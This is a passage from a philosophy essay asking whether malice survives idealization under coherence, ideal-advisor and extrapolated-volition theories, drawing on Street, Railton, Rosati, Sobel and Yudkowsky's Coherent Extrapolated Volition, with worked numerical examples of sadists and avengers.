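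Other critics doubt that coherence alone can settle what is true or valuable. Bertrand Russell objected to coherence theories of truth because a false claim, such as that Bishop Stubbs was hanged, can belong to a perfectly coherent set of claims. In *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, Hussain develops a related objection to constructivists who explain every claim about reasons by further construction, though he finds it hard to tell whether the objection is fatal. Similarly, kindness and cruelty can each belong to a coherent set of values, and coherence gives us no basis for preferring either set. Street would reply that it doesn't have to, because each set gives reasons only to the person who holds it.

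Another difficulty, which Sankaran raises, is that a person can never really be incoherent if her own judgments decide what follows from her judgments. Caligula would count as coherent merely because he thought he was. Sankaran suggests that the reasoning of a person's community determines what her judgments commit her to. This standard is outside the individual, but it doesn't necessarily rule out malice. A fanatic who wants heretics to suffer may have learned from other persecutors what follows from calling someone a heretic.

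### How unlike us Caligula is

Street thinks her conclusion sounds worse than it is because we picture Caligula as a human tyrant. She writes that someone who really had such values and made no mistakes would look like "an interesting visitor from another planet". People share an evolutionary history, and most have attachments and sympathies that conflict with cruelty. Hopster adds that the real Caligula was probably not very reflective or well informed, so he may have been wrong by his own standards to think he had reason to torture people.

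Hopster also suggests that the imaginary Caligula may lack our factual knowledge, since it seems implausible that anyone with that knowledge would keep such values. But Hopster has already stipulated that Caligula knows the relevant facts, so ignorance can't explain the cruelty.

Street's point is a good reason not to expect many people whose whole lives revolve around causing suffering, but it is much less reassuring about people with one malicious want among many ordinary ones. The avenger may love her children, help strangers and hate cruelty to animals, and still want one man to suffer because of what he did. If she believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and innocent people don't, her values need not conflict. The fanatic can likewise be recognizably human, and gentle with everyone he considers innocent.

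Human sadists may be easier to catch in a contradiction, since most of them presumably don't want their own mothers tortured, and they object when someone hurts them. But a sadist who makes no moral claims can want his mother to be safe and a stranger to suffer without contradicting himself, just as a football fan can want one team to win and another to lose.

Real people sometimes turn against their earlier hatreds. Hopster discusses a former Ku Klux Klan member who now despises the racist he used to be. Critics of Street ask how he can say he was wrong then, if his reasons depended only on his values at the time. Hopster answers that the young racist may have had values that already counted against his racism, although he hadn't noticed. Street's view allows this, since she thinks people can be committed to things they have never considered. If the young man had no such values, Hopster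 thinks his older self would be confused to criticize him for missing a reason he could not have found. That goes too far, because the older man can condemn what he used to be without thinking that more reflection would have changed his mind.

A conversion can also go the other way. Someone who grew up despising racism could join the Klan at forty and decide that his earlier tolerance had always conflicted with his loyalty to his own people. If he really had felt that loyalty, he could claim as sincerely as the reformed Klansman that he had become more consistent.

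### Dropping the hatred or the compassion

Coherence doesn't determine whether someone who feels both hatred and compassion should give up the hatred or the compassion. Street thinks they should keep the more deeply held judgment. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* recounts her example of a woman who wants a bowl of chili that contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgment that she should live a long and healthy life supports and is supported by a great many of her other judgments, so it defeats her judgment that she should eat the chili.

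The same method could apply to the hater who has learned that the families in the next valley did not poison the well but did once divert his village's stream. He now judges that they should suffer for the stream, and also that he should spare people suffering whenever he can. Suppose we give each judgment a weight of 20 and add the weights of the other commitments that support it. Pride in his village adds 10 to the hatred, and loyalty to his dead father, who hated the families, adds 15, for a total of 45. His religious upbringing adds 10 to the compassion, and his love for his children adds 20, for a total of 50. He gives up the hatred because it has the lower total.

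But if he had been a little closer to his father, the result would change:

| Weight of loyalty to his father | Total for hatred | Total for compassion | What he gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 50 | Hatred |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | No answer |
| 25 | 55 | 50 | Compassion |

The hater knows the same facts and reasons equally well in every row. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that ties are a serious problem for Street. Its example is a diner who judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. Street holds that people can't genuinely make two judgments they recognize as contradictory, so neither judgment gives the diner a reason. If the hater's two judgments clashed just as directly, he would have no reason either to hurt the families or to spare them.

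Another, easier option is to keep his compassion for everyone except the families. Suppose that he loses 10 points of compassion by making this exception, plus a penalty *u* for making his values less unified. In the top row, he would lose 45 by giving up the hatred, so *u* would have to exceed 35 before coherence removed it. If he thinks the diverted stream justifies the exception, he may not feel that his values are any less unified.

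Penalizing exceptions heavily does not always favour kindness. A fanatic may think that every heretic deserves to suffer but want to spare his brother, who is a heretic. If he has to make his values more unified, he can extend his mercy to all heretics or stop making an exception for his brother. The more firmly he believes that heretics deserve to suffer, the more likely he is to give up the exception.

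### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

Jonathan Bennett examined real and fictional conflicts of this kind in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience torments him because he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He decides to turn Jim in, but when two men come looking for runaway slaves, he can't do it and lies to protect his friend. He thinks he has acted badly out of weakness, rather than concluding that slavery is wrong, and decides not to bother with morality in future.

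Huck's feelings for Jim are his only reason not to turn him in, and they conflict with everything he has learned about right and wrong. He protects Jim because he is inconsistent. If he had become more coherent by keeping the beliefs that best fitted the rest of his moral outlook, he might well have handed Jim over.

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, settled a similar conflict in the opposite way. Bennett quotes his 1943 speech to SS generals about the murder of the Jews, in which he praised his men for enduring the sight of hundreds or thousands of corpses while remaining, as he saw it, decent. He treated their horror as a natural weakness that duty required them to overcome. Bennett also notes that Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which an observer attributed to a lifelong division in his mind. If so, Himmler was not fully coherent. He could have healed the division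 by giving up his principles, but also by losing his remaining sympathy, which would have made him healthier but left him a murderer.

Neither case is a pure test of malice. Huck feels bound by conscience to respect property, not to want Jim to suffer. Himmler's principles depended on false beliefs about race, which full information would have corrected, and he may have wanted the killings partly as a means to benefit Germany, as he saw it. But the cases do show that becoming more consistent can lead a person to give up sympathy as easily as cruelty, particularly when the sympathy is only a feeling and it conflicts with well-developed principles.

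The eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards, Bennett's third example, comes closer to the fanatic. Edwards preached that God rightly torments sinners for ever and that the sight of their torment will make the saved happier. Bennett judged this morality even worse than Himmler's, and doubted that Edwards felt much sympathy that conflicted with it. He advised people to keep checking their principles against their sympathies and to revise the principles when the two conflict. This would have helped Huck and might have stopped Himmler. But the advice favours sympathy, which consistency alone does not require, and someone who felt no pity for the damned would find no conflict and so no reason to revise his principles.

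## Ideal advisors: Railton, Rosati and Sobel

Some philosophers define a person's good by what an *ideal advisor* would want for him. The advisor is an imaginary version of the person himself, with full information and no errors of reasoning. A cruel man who feels no pity and accepts no principle against cruelty can be perfectly consistent and still be ruining his life. Perhaps his friends avoid him, he has been to prison twice, and he would be happier with other tastes. His ideal advisor might then tell him to give up cruelty for his own sake.

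### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the best-known version of this theory. Railton imagines a second version of an actual person, A, and calls him A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual condition. Something is good for A if it would satisfy the interests A+ identifies.

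Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear liquids and how quickly they would help. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, and these are what is good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

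Earlier versions of the informed-desire view asked what the informed person would want for himself. That gives odd results, because A+ and A need different things. A may badly need information that A+ already has and so doesn't want. An essay on ideal advisors co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts, although her informed self already knows. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton avoids these results by asking A+ for advice about A's situation.

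This change affects the misinformed hater. His informed self knows that nobody poisoned the well and so has no need to investigate, but may want the hater to investigate and learn the truth. Now suppose that all the hater's friends also hate the families in the next valley and would shun anyone who stopped. His informed self no longer hates the families over the well, but may still want the hater to go on hating them so that he isn't lonely. The hater would benefit from having the hatred, not from the families' suffering, so pretending to hate them might work just as well. But if he is a poor liar, his informed self may prefer that he really hate them.

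### What the advisor would tell a sadist

The advisor considers only what is good for the sadist. The victim's pain matters to the advisor only if the sadist cares about the victim, or if the pain leads to something bad for the sadist, such as a prison sentence.

Suppose that a year of cruelty gives a sadist 30 units of enjoyment, and that going to prison would take away 60. How much he loses in friendships and how likely he is to go to prison both depend on where he lives.

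| Circumstances | Enjoyment | Lost friendships | Expected cost of prison | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A village where people talk | 30 | 25 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | −13 |
| A city where he hides it well | 30 | 5 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | +22 |
| A prison where he is a guard and the other guards approve | 30 | 0 | 0 | +30 |

In the village, the advisor would want him to give up cruelty. In the city and the prison, the advisor would want this only if another way of life were better for him. Suppose the man in the city could learn to love gardening, which would be worth 40 units a year to him. If he could lose his taste for cruelty painlessly, his advisor would recommend gardening. But if he would miss cruelty so much that he lost 20 units a year, gardening would be worth only 20, and the advisor would want him to keep his cruelty, which is worth 22.

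A malicious man's ideal advisor would know which victims nobody would believe, and might want him to prefer them. In that case, the man's desire would be more dangerous because it was better informed.

Railton accepts that cruelty could be good for someone. In a footnote, he writes that some people may be made so that they need unappealing things to flourish, and that denying this would be "wishful thinking". He would rather say that cruel desires are not morally good than that satisfying them could never benefit anyone. Slote took a similar view of sadistic pleasures.

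Still, Railton gives reasons to expect that cruelty usually goes badly for the cruel person. He thinks evolution favoured people who could live successfully with others, so most people suffer when they are isolated. He also thinks people often learn what is good for them by trial and error. As his story about Lonnie continues, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and then happens to buy 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He feels better, and after several more trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill. A bully who keeps losing friends might lose his taste for bullying in the same way.

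But people can also become less sympathetic as they learn what suits them. Railton describes a worker who moves from the shop floor into management and becomes less inclined to respond to employees' complaints than he once wanted managers to be. A new prison guard whose colleagues admire cruelty could learn to enjoy it in the same way.

Railton says that learning that full reflection doesn't support a desire would count against acting on it, but might not remove it. So even when the advisor recommends giving up cruelty, the sadist in the village may wish he had other tastes and still have the same malicious desire.

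### Counting the victim's interests

Railton accounts for moral rightness separately. He asks what would be rational if everyone had full and vivid information and the interests of everyone affected counted equally. To compare two people's interests, we imagine being each of them and ask whose interest we would care more about satisfying. If the guard gains 30 units from tormenting a prisoner who loses 80, the balance is −50, so the torment is wrong even though it is good for the guard.

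Railton counts the interests that A+ would identify, so the guard's interest in cruelty counts. He gives everyone's interests equal weight and, unlike Harsanyi, does not exclude malicious ones. Enough sadists could therefore outweigh their victim, as in Hare's theory. Here, three guards who each gained 30 units would be enough.

A second difficulty arises even when the torment is wrong. Railton holds that a rational person may have no reason to do what is morally right. He borrows Hume's sensible knave, who breaks his word and steals whenever it suits him. Railton imagines the knave conceding that his attitude is unjust and adding, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands justice but doesn't value it. The guard's informed self could similarly know that tormenting prisoners is wrong and still want the guard to enjoy it.

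Railton thinks that groups whose interests a society ignores tend to become discontented, and that they sometimes force others to consider their interests by resisting. This could change the advice to the guard. If the prisoners could organize a riot with a 50 per cent chance of making him lose 70 units, tormenting them would bring him 30 units but an expected loss of 35. The advisor would then recommend restraint, but only because the prisoners had become more dangerous. Railton points out that plantation slavery lasted for hundreds of years, so victims can't rely on this mechanism.

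### Whether the sadist should listen

An ideal advisor may differ from the person he advises in more than knowledge. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that an ideal advisor's wishes may not. In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor has to empathize with them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

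This partly supports the hopeful view of idealization. One of the sadist's options is to become a loyal friend, and his advisor may need sympathy to understand fully what that life would be like. Once he has it, the advisor might find cruelty sickening and want the sadist to give it up even in the city or the prison, where it benefits him. In that case, full information would have removed the advisor's malice, but only by giving him an emotional capacity that the sadist lacks.

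The sadist could reply that this gentle person isn't really him. Shemmer reports that Rosati considers this reply but isn't sure how much it proves. She thinks an informed self can have authority over us without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as it addresses the concerns that made us look for a better informed point of view. A sadist who wonders why he is so lonely may therefore have reason to listen to his gentle advisor, but the advisor won't address the concern of one who wants to know how to hurt people without getting caught.

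The same process could make a kind person's advisor worse. If understanding a life requires having the feelings that go with it, a gentle nurse's advisor must be capable of enjoying cruelty, because the nurse could have become a cruel one. Rosati, as Shemmer summarizes her, also warns that the changes needed for full information might introduce repugnant character traits. We can't assume that an advisor who understands both kindness and cruelty from the inside will prefer kindness.

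Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that the changes are beneficial, so the informed self keeps its authority. He also argues that a person's ideals are part of what motivates him. This helps with a sadist who wishes he were gentle, since his advisor can take that ideal into account, but not with one who is content as he is. New sympathy would benefit his victims, but the advisor was supposed to determine whether it would benefit *him*, so we can't assume that it would in order to give the advisor authority.

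Loeb (1995) argues that full-information theories appeal to two intuitions that no single theory can satisfy. One is that a person's good must be able to motivate that person. The sadist's case shows how hard it is to meet this requirement as his advisor gains more information. An advisor who still shares the sadist's tastes can easily motivate him but will often recommend cruelty, while an advisor changed by sympathy may reject cruelty, but the sadist may not care.

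### Malice towards oneself

Shemmer points out that an advisor also needs some goodwill towards the person he advises. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, that wish shows what John wants, not what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if a man's informed self wants leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self, we should conclude that he has a perverse desire to see his actual self suffer, not that hard labour is good for him. We could require the advisor to be benevolent, but Shemmer says this would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory was supposed to explain.

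A sadist's fully informed self might regard his ignorant, blundering counterpart as one more person to enjoy hurting. Railton's wording makes this less likely, because the informed self, A+, has to say what he would want if he were in the place of his actual self, A, and few sadists want to suffer themselves. But Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has in his superior position. Even if A+ were benevolent towards A, that wouldn't protect A's victims.

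Shemmer proposes a different constraint, that the advisor should give only advice he could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. Shemmer's example is an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require. Under the constraint, he can't simply want his actual self to convert too. The constraint would protect a tolerant man whose informed self had joined a sect that persecutes heretics, but it would also protect a fanatic whose informed self had become tolerant, if the facts did not require that change either.

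### One mind and many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach "unworkable", though he later defended idealizing desires. As crazy88 explains, his argument starts from the claims that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make us unable to experience another without bias.

Suppose the sadist's advisor has to compare life as a prison guard with life as a nurse. On the *serial* model, he lives one life and then the other, remembering the first. If he is a nurse first, he will hear the prisoners' screams as someone who remembers caring for dying patients. The real guard would have no such memories, so the advisor hasn't learned what the guard's life would be like for the guard.

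On the *amnesia* model, the advisor forgets each life before starting the next, which keeps the lives separate, and recovers all his memories at the end. But Sobel argues that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. The advisor would remember both how much he enjoyed the screams and how much he loved his patients. He might be horrified by the first memory or contemptuous of the second, and neither reaction would be the one he had at the time.

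Sobel has three further objections. People's outlooks change as they age, so a man has one informed self at twenty and another at sixty, and they may give conflicting advice. The amnesia procedure might drive the advisor mad. And an advisor who has grown used to perfection might think the actual self is so limited that it would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives after severe brain damage.

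Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by considering personality. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is easy because our tastes stay the same whichever we eat. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle. As Norlin puts her point, an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so much between them that he would have no independent personality left with which to prefer either. The same problem arises when the choice is between cruelty and kindness.

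These arguments don't prove that an ideal advisor is impossible. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine one leads to difficult problems. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's paper by the writer Gwern, says that madness and contempt are human failings, which a sufficiently powerful mind need not have. It also describes a reply by Anton Tupa, who thinks that an advisor can judge a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Tupa seems right about Lonnie, since Lonnie-Plus doesn't have to drink the milk to know what it would do. His reply is less convincing about the guard and the nurse. An advisor could know exactly how much the guard would enjoy his work and how content the nurse would be, and still need some values of his own to decide how much each kind of satisfaction matters.

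Another response is to require less information. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Gwern's outline quotes a similar suggestion by the philosopher Mark Murphy. Murphy (1999) also cites Sobel's remark that the limits full information removes play a fundamental part in how we come to value things, which gives this response some support.

But malice is more likely to survive idealization when the idealized person has less information. According to Gwern's outline, Loeb objected that if only the science of a person's own day counts, what is good for that person depends implausibly on the period. If chemists learned how to test old wells in 1850, a man who hated his neighbours over a poisoning he wrongly blamed on them would still have hated them under idealization in 1849, but not in 1850.

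### The same facts in two orders

Railton recognized that the order in which A+ learns things could be a problem. He argued that we often know how a small change in someone's beliefs would affect his desires. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting milk if he learned what it would do to him. Since a large change in belief can happen through many small ones, we might work out step by step what A+ would want. But Railton noted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect what A+ ends up wanting, which he called "a big 'if'".

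Consider an avenger whose wish to see a man suffer has a strength of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. She is about to learn two true facts about him. As a boy he suffered regular beatings, and after he ruined her he laughed about it with his friends. Suppose that she reacts as follows:

- When she learns about the beatings, pity lowers her wish by 30 points, unless it is already 60 or more. In that case she thinks that he of all people should have known better, and her wish stays the same.
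- When she learns about the laughter, her wish rises by 30 points, unless it is already below 30. In that case she finds the laughter more pathetic than wicked, and her wish rises by only 5.

| Order | At the start | After the first fact | After the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatings, then laughter | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| Laughter, then beatings | 50 | 80 | 80 |

She ends up with the same information either way, but with a weak wish in one case and a strong one in the other. If each fact lowered or raised her wish by 30 whatever she already felt, she would end at 50 in both cases. Order matters here because what she already feels affects how she reacts to what she learns.

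Brandt's method of repeated exposure to the facts would widen the difference between the two results. If she goes over the facts again in the same order, her wish falls from 25 to 5 in the first case and rises from 80 to the maximum of 100 in the second.

Neither of these reactions requires a false belief, though a defender of full information could answer that one of them must involve a mistake. A fully informed avenger would know, for instance, if the man laughed out of embarrassment. But she could know everything about what he felt and still care about the same facts in different ways, taking his childhood as a reason for pity or as a reason to think he should have known better.

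Railton also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so if A+'s beliefs are completely fixed, perhaps his desires are too. He calls this another big "if". The pattern could also arise partly because people's desires influence what they believe, as the experiments by Rai and colleagues suggest. In that case, correcting everyone's beliefs would not make their desires as similar as their beliefs.

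We could also avoid the problem of order by giving the advisor all the facts at once, as Firth does with his ideal observer. No human mind can take in everything at once, so we would first have to change hers. In criticizing Brandt, Velleman noted that many different changes could make a person capable of knowing everything, and each might leave her with different desires. Choosing among these changes is much like choosing an order.

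The avenger's numbers are invented, and psychologists would have to find out how often real hatred depends on the order in which people learn the facts. Order clearly doesn't always matter. The hater whose wish rests almost entirely on the story about the well will lose most of it whenever he learns the truth, and some sadists may stay cruel whatever they learn first. But for people between these extremes, there may be no fact about whether their hatred would survive full information, because it would survive if they learned things in some orders but not in others, and nothing about the person would make one order the correct one.

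Railton might reply that facts about the person, not the advisor's wishes, make something good for him. He says that Lonnie's dehydration and the rest of his condition explain why Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink clear liquids. This reply works well for Lonnie, because his informed selves would presumably all agree. But Railton identifies the relevant facts as those on which A+ would base his view. If one of the avenger's informed selves wants her to forgive and another wants her to take revenge, both can base their advice on the same facts about her.

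We could let the informed selves vote. crazy88 describes a model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which versions of a person who developed along different paths form a parliament and vote and trade with one another. This would produce an answer, but somebody has to decide which versions get seats, since even ten facts can be learned in 3,628,800 different orders. If 60 per cent of the avenger's informed selves still wanted revenge, a representative parliament might support it, and one that left out the angriest might not. crazy88 acknowledges that the choice of members matters, since a parliament chosen at random could have a majority whose lives had driven them mad.

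One reader of Gwern's outline suggested accepting the disagreement instead. If some informed selves recommend one life and others another, then perhaps neither life is better, just as there may be no answer to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Railton similarly allows that several options may be equally good for a person. This is sensible for a choice between two careers, but it also means that the avenger makes no mistake about her own good if she keeps her hatred, and she will probably side with the informed selves who already agree with her.

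## Extrapolating one person's volition

An ideal advisor knows more and reasons better than the person he advises, but he may be just as cruel. Yet an avenger may be ashamed of her vindictiveness and wish she were more forgiving, and it seems reasonable to count that wish when we ask what she really wants. Yudkowsky (2004) counts it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he defines a person's *extrapolated volition* as, roughly, what she would want if she knew more, reasoned further and were more as she wishes to be.

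His proposal for AI combines the volitions of everyone alive. The AI would first need some idea of each person's volition, and we can examine that step separately. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that people often use the proposal's name, or the initials CEV, for the idealized wants of a single person.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A, and his *volition* is to take box B. A friend who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would have done what he asked without helping him.

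### The four clauses

Yudkowsky imagines improving people in four ways. First, he imagines that they "knew more", as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is. This would remove most of the misinformed hater's hatred, since he would learn that nobody poisoned the well.

The second is that they "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to thinking more cleverly. Someone planning to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Likewise, someone seeking revenge might use an extra week to find a simpler way to ruin her enemy.

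She would also have time to consider arguments against revenge. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, one of the feuding families in *Romeo and Juliet*. He could change his mind after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations over time. But this argument matters to him only if he cares about civilization, and even then he may conclude that revenge does too much harm and still want it as badly as before.

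The third clause is "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky thinks everyone would change some part of themselves if they could. This clause most clearly separates his proposal from Railton's, because it lets people's hopes about their own character change what they want.

The fourth condition is that people "had grown up farther together". People influence each other, and Yudkowsky hopes to include the social forces that make them nicer, rather than work out what someone would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. Company can also make people worse. A fanatic who spent another fifty years among fanatics might become more certain that heretics should suffer. But Yudkowsky means all of humanity growing up together, so this fanatic would grow up with the heretics as well.

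Yudkowsky adds that a person's volition should include only the desires that the person would want included. A man who is ashamed of enjoying his rival's misfortunes could therefore ask for that enjoyment not to count. Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences for everyone, but Yudkowsky lets each person decide what to exclude, so a man who is proud of his malice would presumably keep it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

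These improvements won't always give a clear answer, so Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the result. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

*Spread* is the extent to which we can't predict what the person would want. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or calculate today. Suppose an avenger would forgive her enemy in 60 of 100 ways she might develop but not in the other 40, perhaps because she would learn the same facts in a different order. Her volition about revenge then has a large spread. Yudkowsky says the wish to be a better person can increase spread if someone hasn't decided what sort of person to become, or reduce it if becoming nicer would settle many other choices.

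*Muddle* is inconsistency. Someone is muddled about bananas if he would not want a banana after getting one but would complain if he didn't get one. Someone who wants revenge would be muddled in the same way if she would regret taking it but would also resent missing the chance.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now:

| Distance | How the present person would react | Example |
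|---|---|---|
| Short | He would readily agree once someone explained it | The hater learns that nobody poisoned the well |
| Medium | He would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | An avenger comes to see, over several years, why she should forgive |
| Long | He would find it incomprehensible | An avenger forgives for reasons that no one could explain to her today |

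Yudkowsky thinks people acting on each other's behalf should rarely extrapolate volition beyond short distances, because they are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of interfering in others' lives to help them. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that. Yudkowsky allows a sufficiently capable AI to extrapolate further.

Spread, muddle and distance don't measure malice. A sadist has very little of any of them if he would enjoy cruelty however his life went, never regrets it and would readily agree with this description of himself. By these measures, his volition is easier to trust than that of someone who wants revenge but is struggling to forgive.

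### Fred wants to kill Steve

Yudkowsky returns to Fred to explain the third clause. He first supposes that Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man called Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve for him would not help Fred. Yudkowsky would refuse to kill Steve in any case because of his own ethics, but he wants to know whether it would count as help.

In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. If that were his real reason, killing Steve would be only a derived want, and Fred would lose interest in it if the police arrested Steve first.

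Yudkowsky then imagines looking directly into Fred's mind and finding the following:

1. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the talk of protecting others is a rationalization.
2. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
3. Fred hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually realize that such beings are a myth, but his wish to stop hating will grow stronger over the years.
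4. If his hatred diminished, Fred would reject the idea of killing Steve and be horrified that he had ever wanted to.

Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. He thinks that if people could routinely alter their own minds, Fred's later horror would seem as ordinary as his regret at choosing the wrong box.

When Fred learns that he is acting from hatred, he loses his excuse. His belief about hatred then gives him a reason not to kill Steve, but he could accept this and still hate him. He might even be delighted if Steve lost his job or fell seriously ill, since his principle concerns only killing. The malice disappears only because Fred hopes to stop hating, which gives us a reason to extrapolate a version of him whose hatred has faded.

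Suppose that Fred approves of his hatred. He thinks that Steve has earned it and that only a weak man would let it go. When he learns that he was never trying to protect anyone, he answers that hating Steve is a good reason to kill him. With more time to think, he finds a safer way to do it. If he were more the person he wishes he were, he would hate Steve without the moments of pity that now embarrass him.

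| Fred's attitude | His view of killing Steve | His hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating | Rejects it | Removed |
| Thinks hatred never justifies killing but is content to hate | Rejects it | Unchanged |
| Thinks hatred can justify killing but hopes to stop hating | Rejects it once the hatred has gone | Removed |
| Approves of his hatred | Still wants to do it | Unchanged, or stronger and better informed |

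The last Fred might also be horrified if we reduced his hatred, but that would not show what he really wants now. We could equally make a gentle woman hate Steve and find that she would be glad to kill him, which would not show that she wants to kill him now. Arbital gives a similar example, in which taking a pill that makes someone want to murder children would not make it right for him to murder them. Fred's later horror is relevant in the original story because he already wanted to become someone who would feel it. Without that wish, reducing his hatred is something we do to him, however much better it would be for Steve.

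Arbital has a milder version of Fred's story. A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he is doing so out of goodness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would see how bitter he is towards people who wear green shoes, and he would give up the campaign because he doesn't think bitterness is a good reason for a law. Another campaigner could read the same printout about himself and conclude that people in green shoes deserve his bitterness.

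### Wanting to want

Fred's hope is a *second-order desire*, a desire about his own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of what a person is. He compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants not to act on the craving, while the willing addict is happy with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. The first Fred resembles the unwilling addict, and the Fred who approves of his hatred resembles the willing one.

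Frankfurt also described a *wanton*, who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him. A sadist could be like this, neither proud nor ashamed of his cruelty. Such a sadist has no wish to be different, so we have nothing to extrapolate under the third clause.

David Lewis went further in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) and proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict can crave a drug without valuing it, because he would rather not crave it. For Lewis, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we imagined it as fully and vividly as possible. On his account of valuing, the first Fred wants Steve's death but doesn't value it, while a sadist who is glad to be one does value suffering.

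Second-order desires are no more certain to be kind than other desires. If Huckleberry Finn had become more like the person he thought he should be, he might have handed Jim over. Himmler wanted his men to overcome their horror at killing. We also need a reason to let a second-order desire overrule the desire it conflicts with. Arbital lists greater self-control as one way to extrapolate a person, but notes that this raises questions about which parts of the self should control the others. When Huck's affection and his conscience conflict, most readers side with his affection because they think slavery is wrong, not because of which desire is second-order.

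### How common Fred's hope is

Whether the third clause would remove much malice depends on how many malicious people share Fred's hope. Yudkowsky doubted that most people lack the wish to be better, since the wish looks culturally universal. But he called this reasoning worthless because it was only intuition, and noted that history books seldom record interviews with below-average people.

Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin collected better evidence in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020). They asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people, who knew members of the first group well, rated those members' traits and said how much they wanted them to change. Both groups were less interested in changing morally relevant traits, such as compassion, honesty and fairness, than in changing traits such as anxiety, sociability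 and productiveness. This remained true after the researchers accounted for people's existing traits.

These people still had some wish to become morally better, though a weaker one, and few of them were likely to be consumed by hatred. Some may also have seen little need to improve because they overestimated how kind they were. An extrapolated person would know how he really treats others, and if he had always thought of himself as kind, he might be ashamed. But the study is evidence against assuming that most people share Fred's strong wish to become morally better.

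In *Lighten the Darkness* (2023), the psychologist Nathan Hudson reported that activities meant to make people more agreeable also reduced their psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). This supports a hopeful view, because someone who only wants to get on better with his colleagues may become less callous without intending to. However, these three traits do not include sadism, and a person can score highly on them while harming others only as a means to what he wants.

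Malicious people probably differ greatly in how they feel about their malice. David Althaus, who writes about dangerous personality traits and ideologies, thinks some people with sadistic or psychopathic traits would get rid of their malevolent urges if they could, while others approve of them and regard empathy as a weakness. He doesn't claim to know how many belong to each group, so there is no reliable estimate of how much malice Fred's kind of hope would remove.

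### Why power and safety might make people kinder

Oliver Habryka argues for optimism in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He doesn't deny that Putin has done terrible things, but asks what Putin would want if he no longer had to defend his power, could learn any fact he liked and could make himself wiser.

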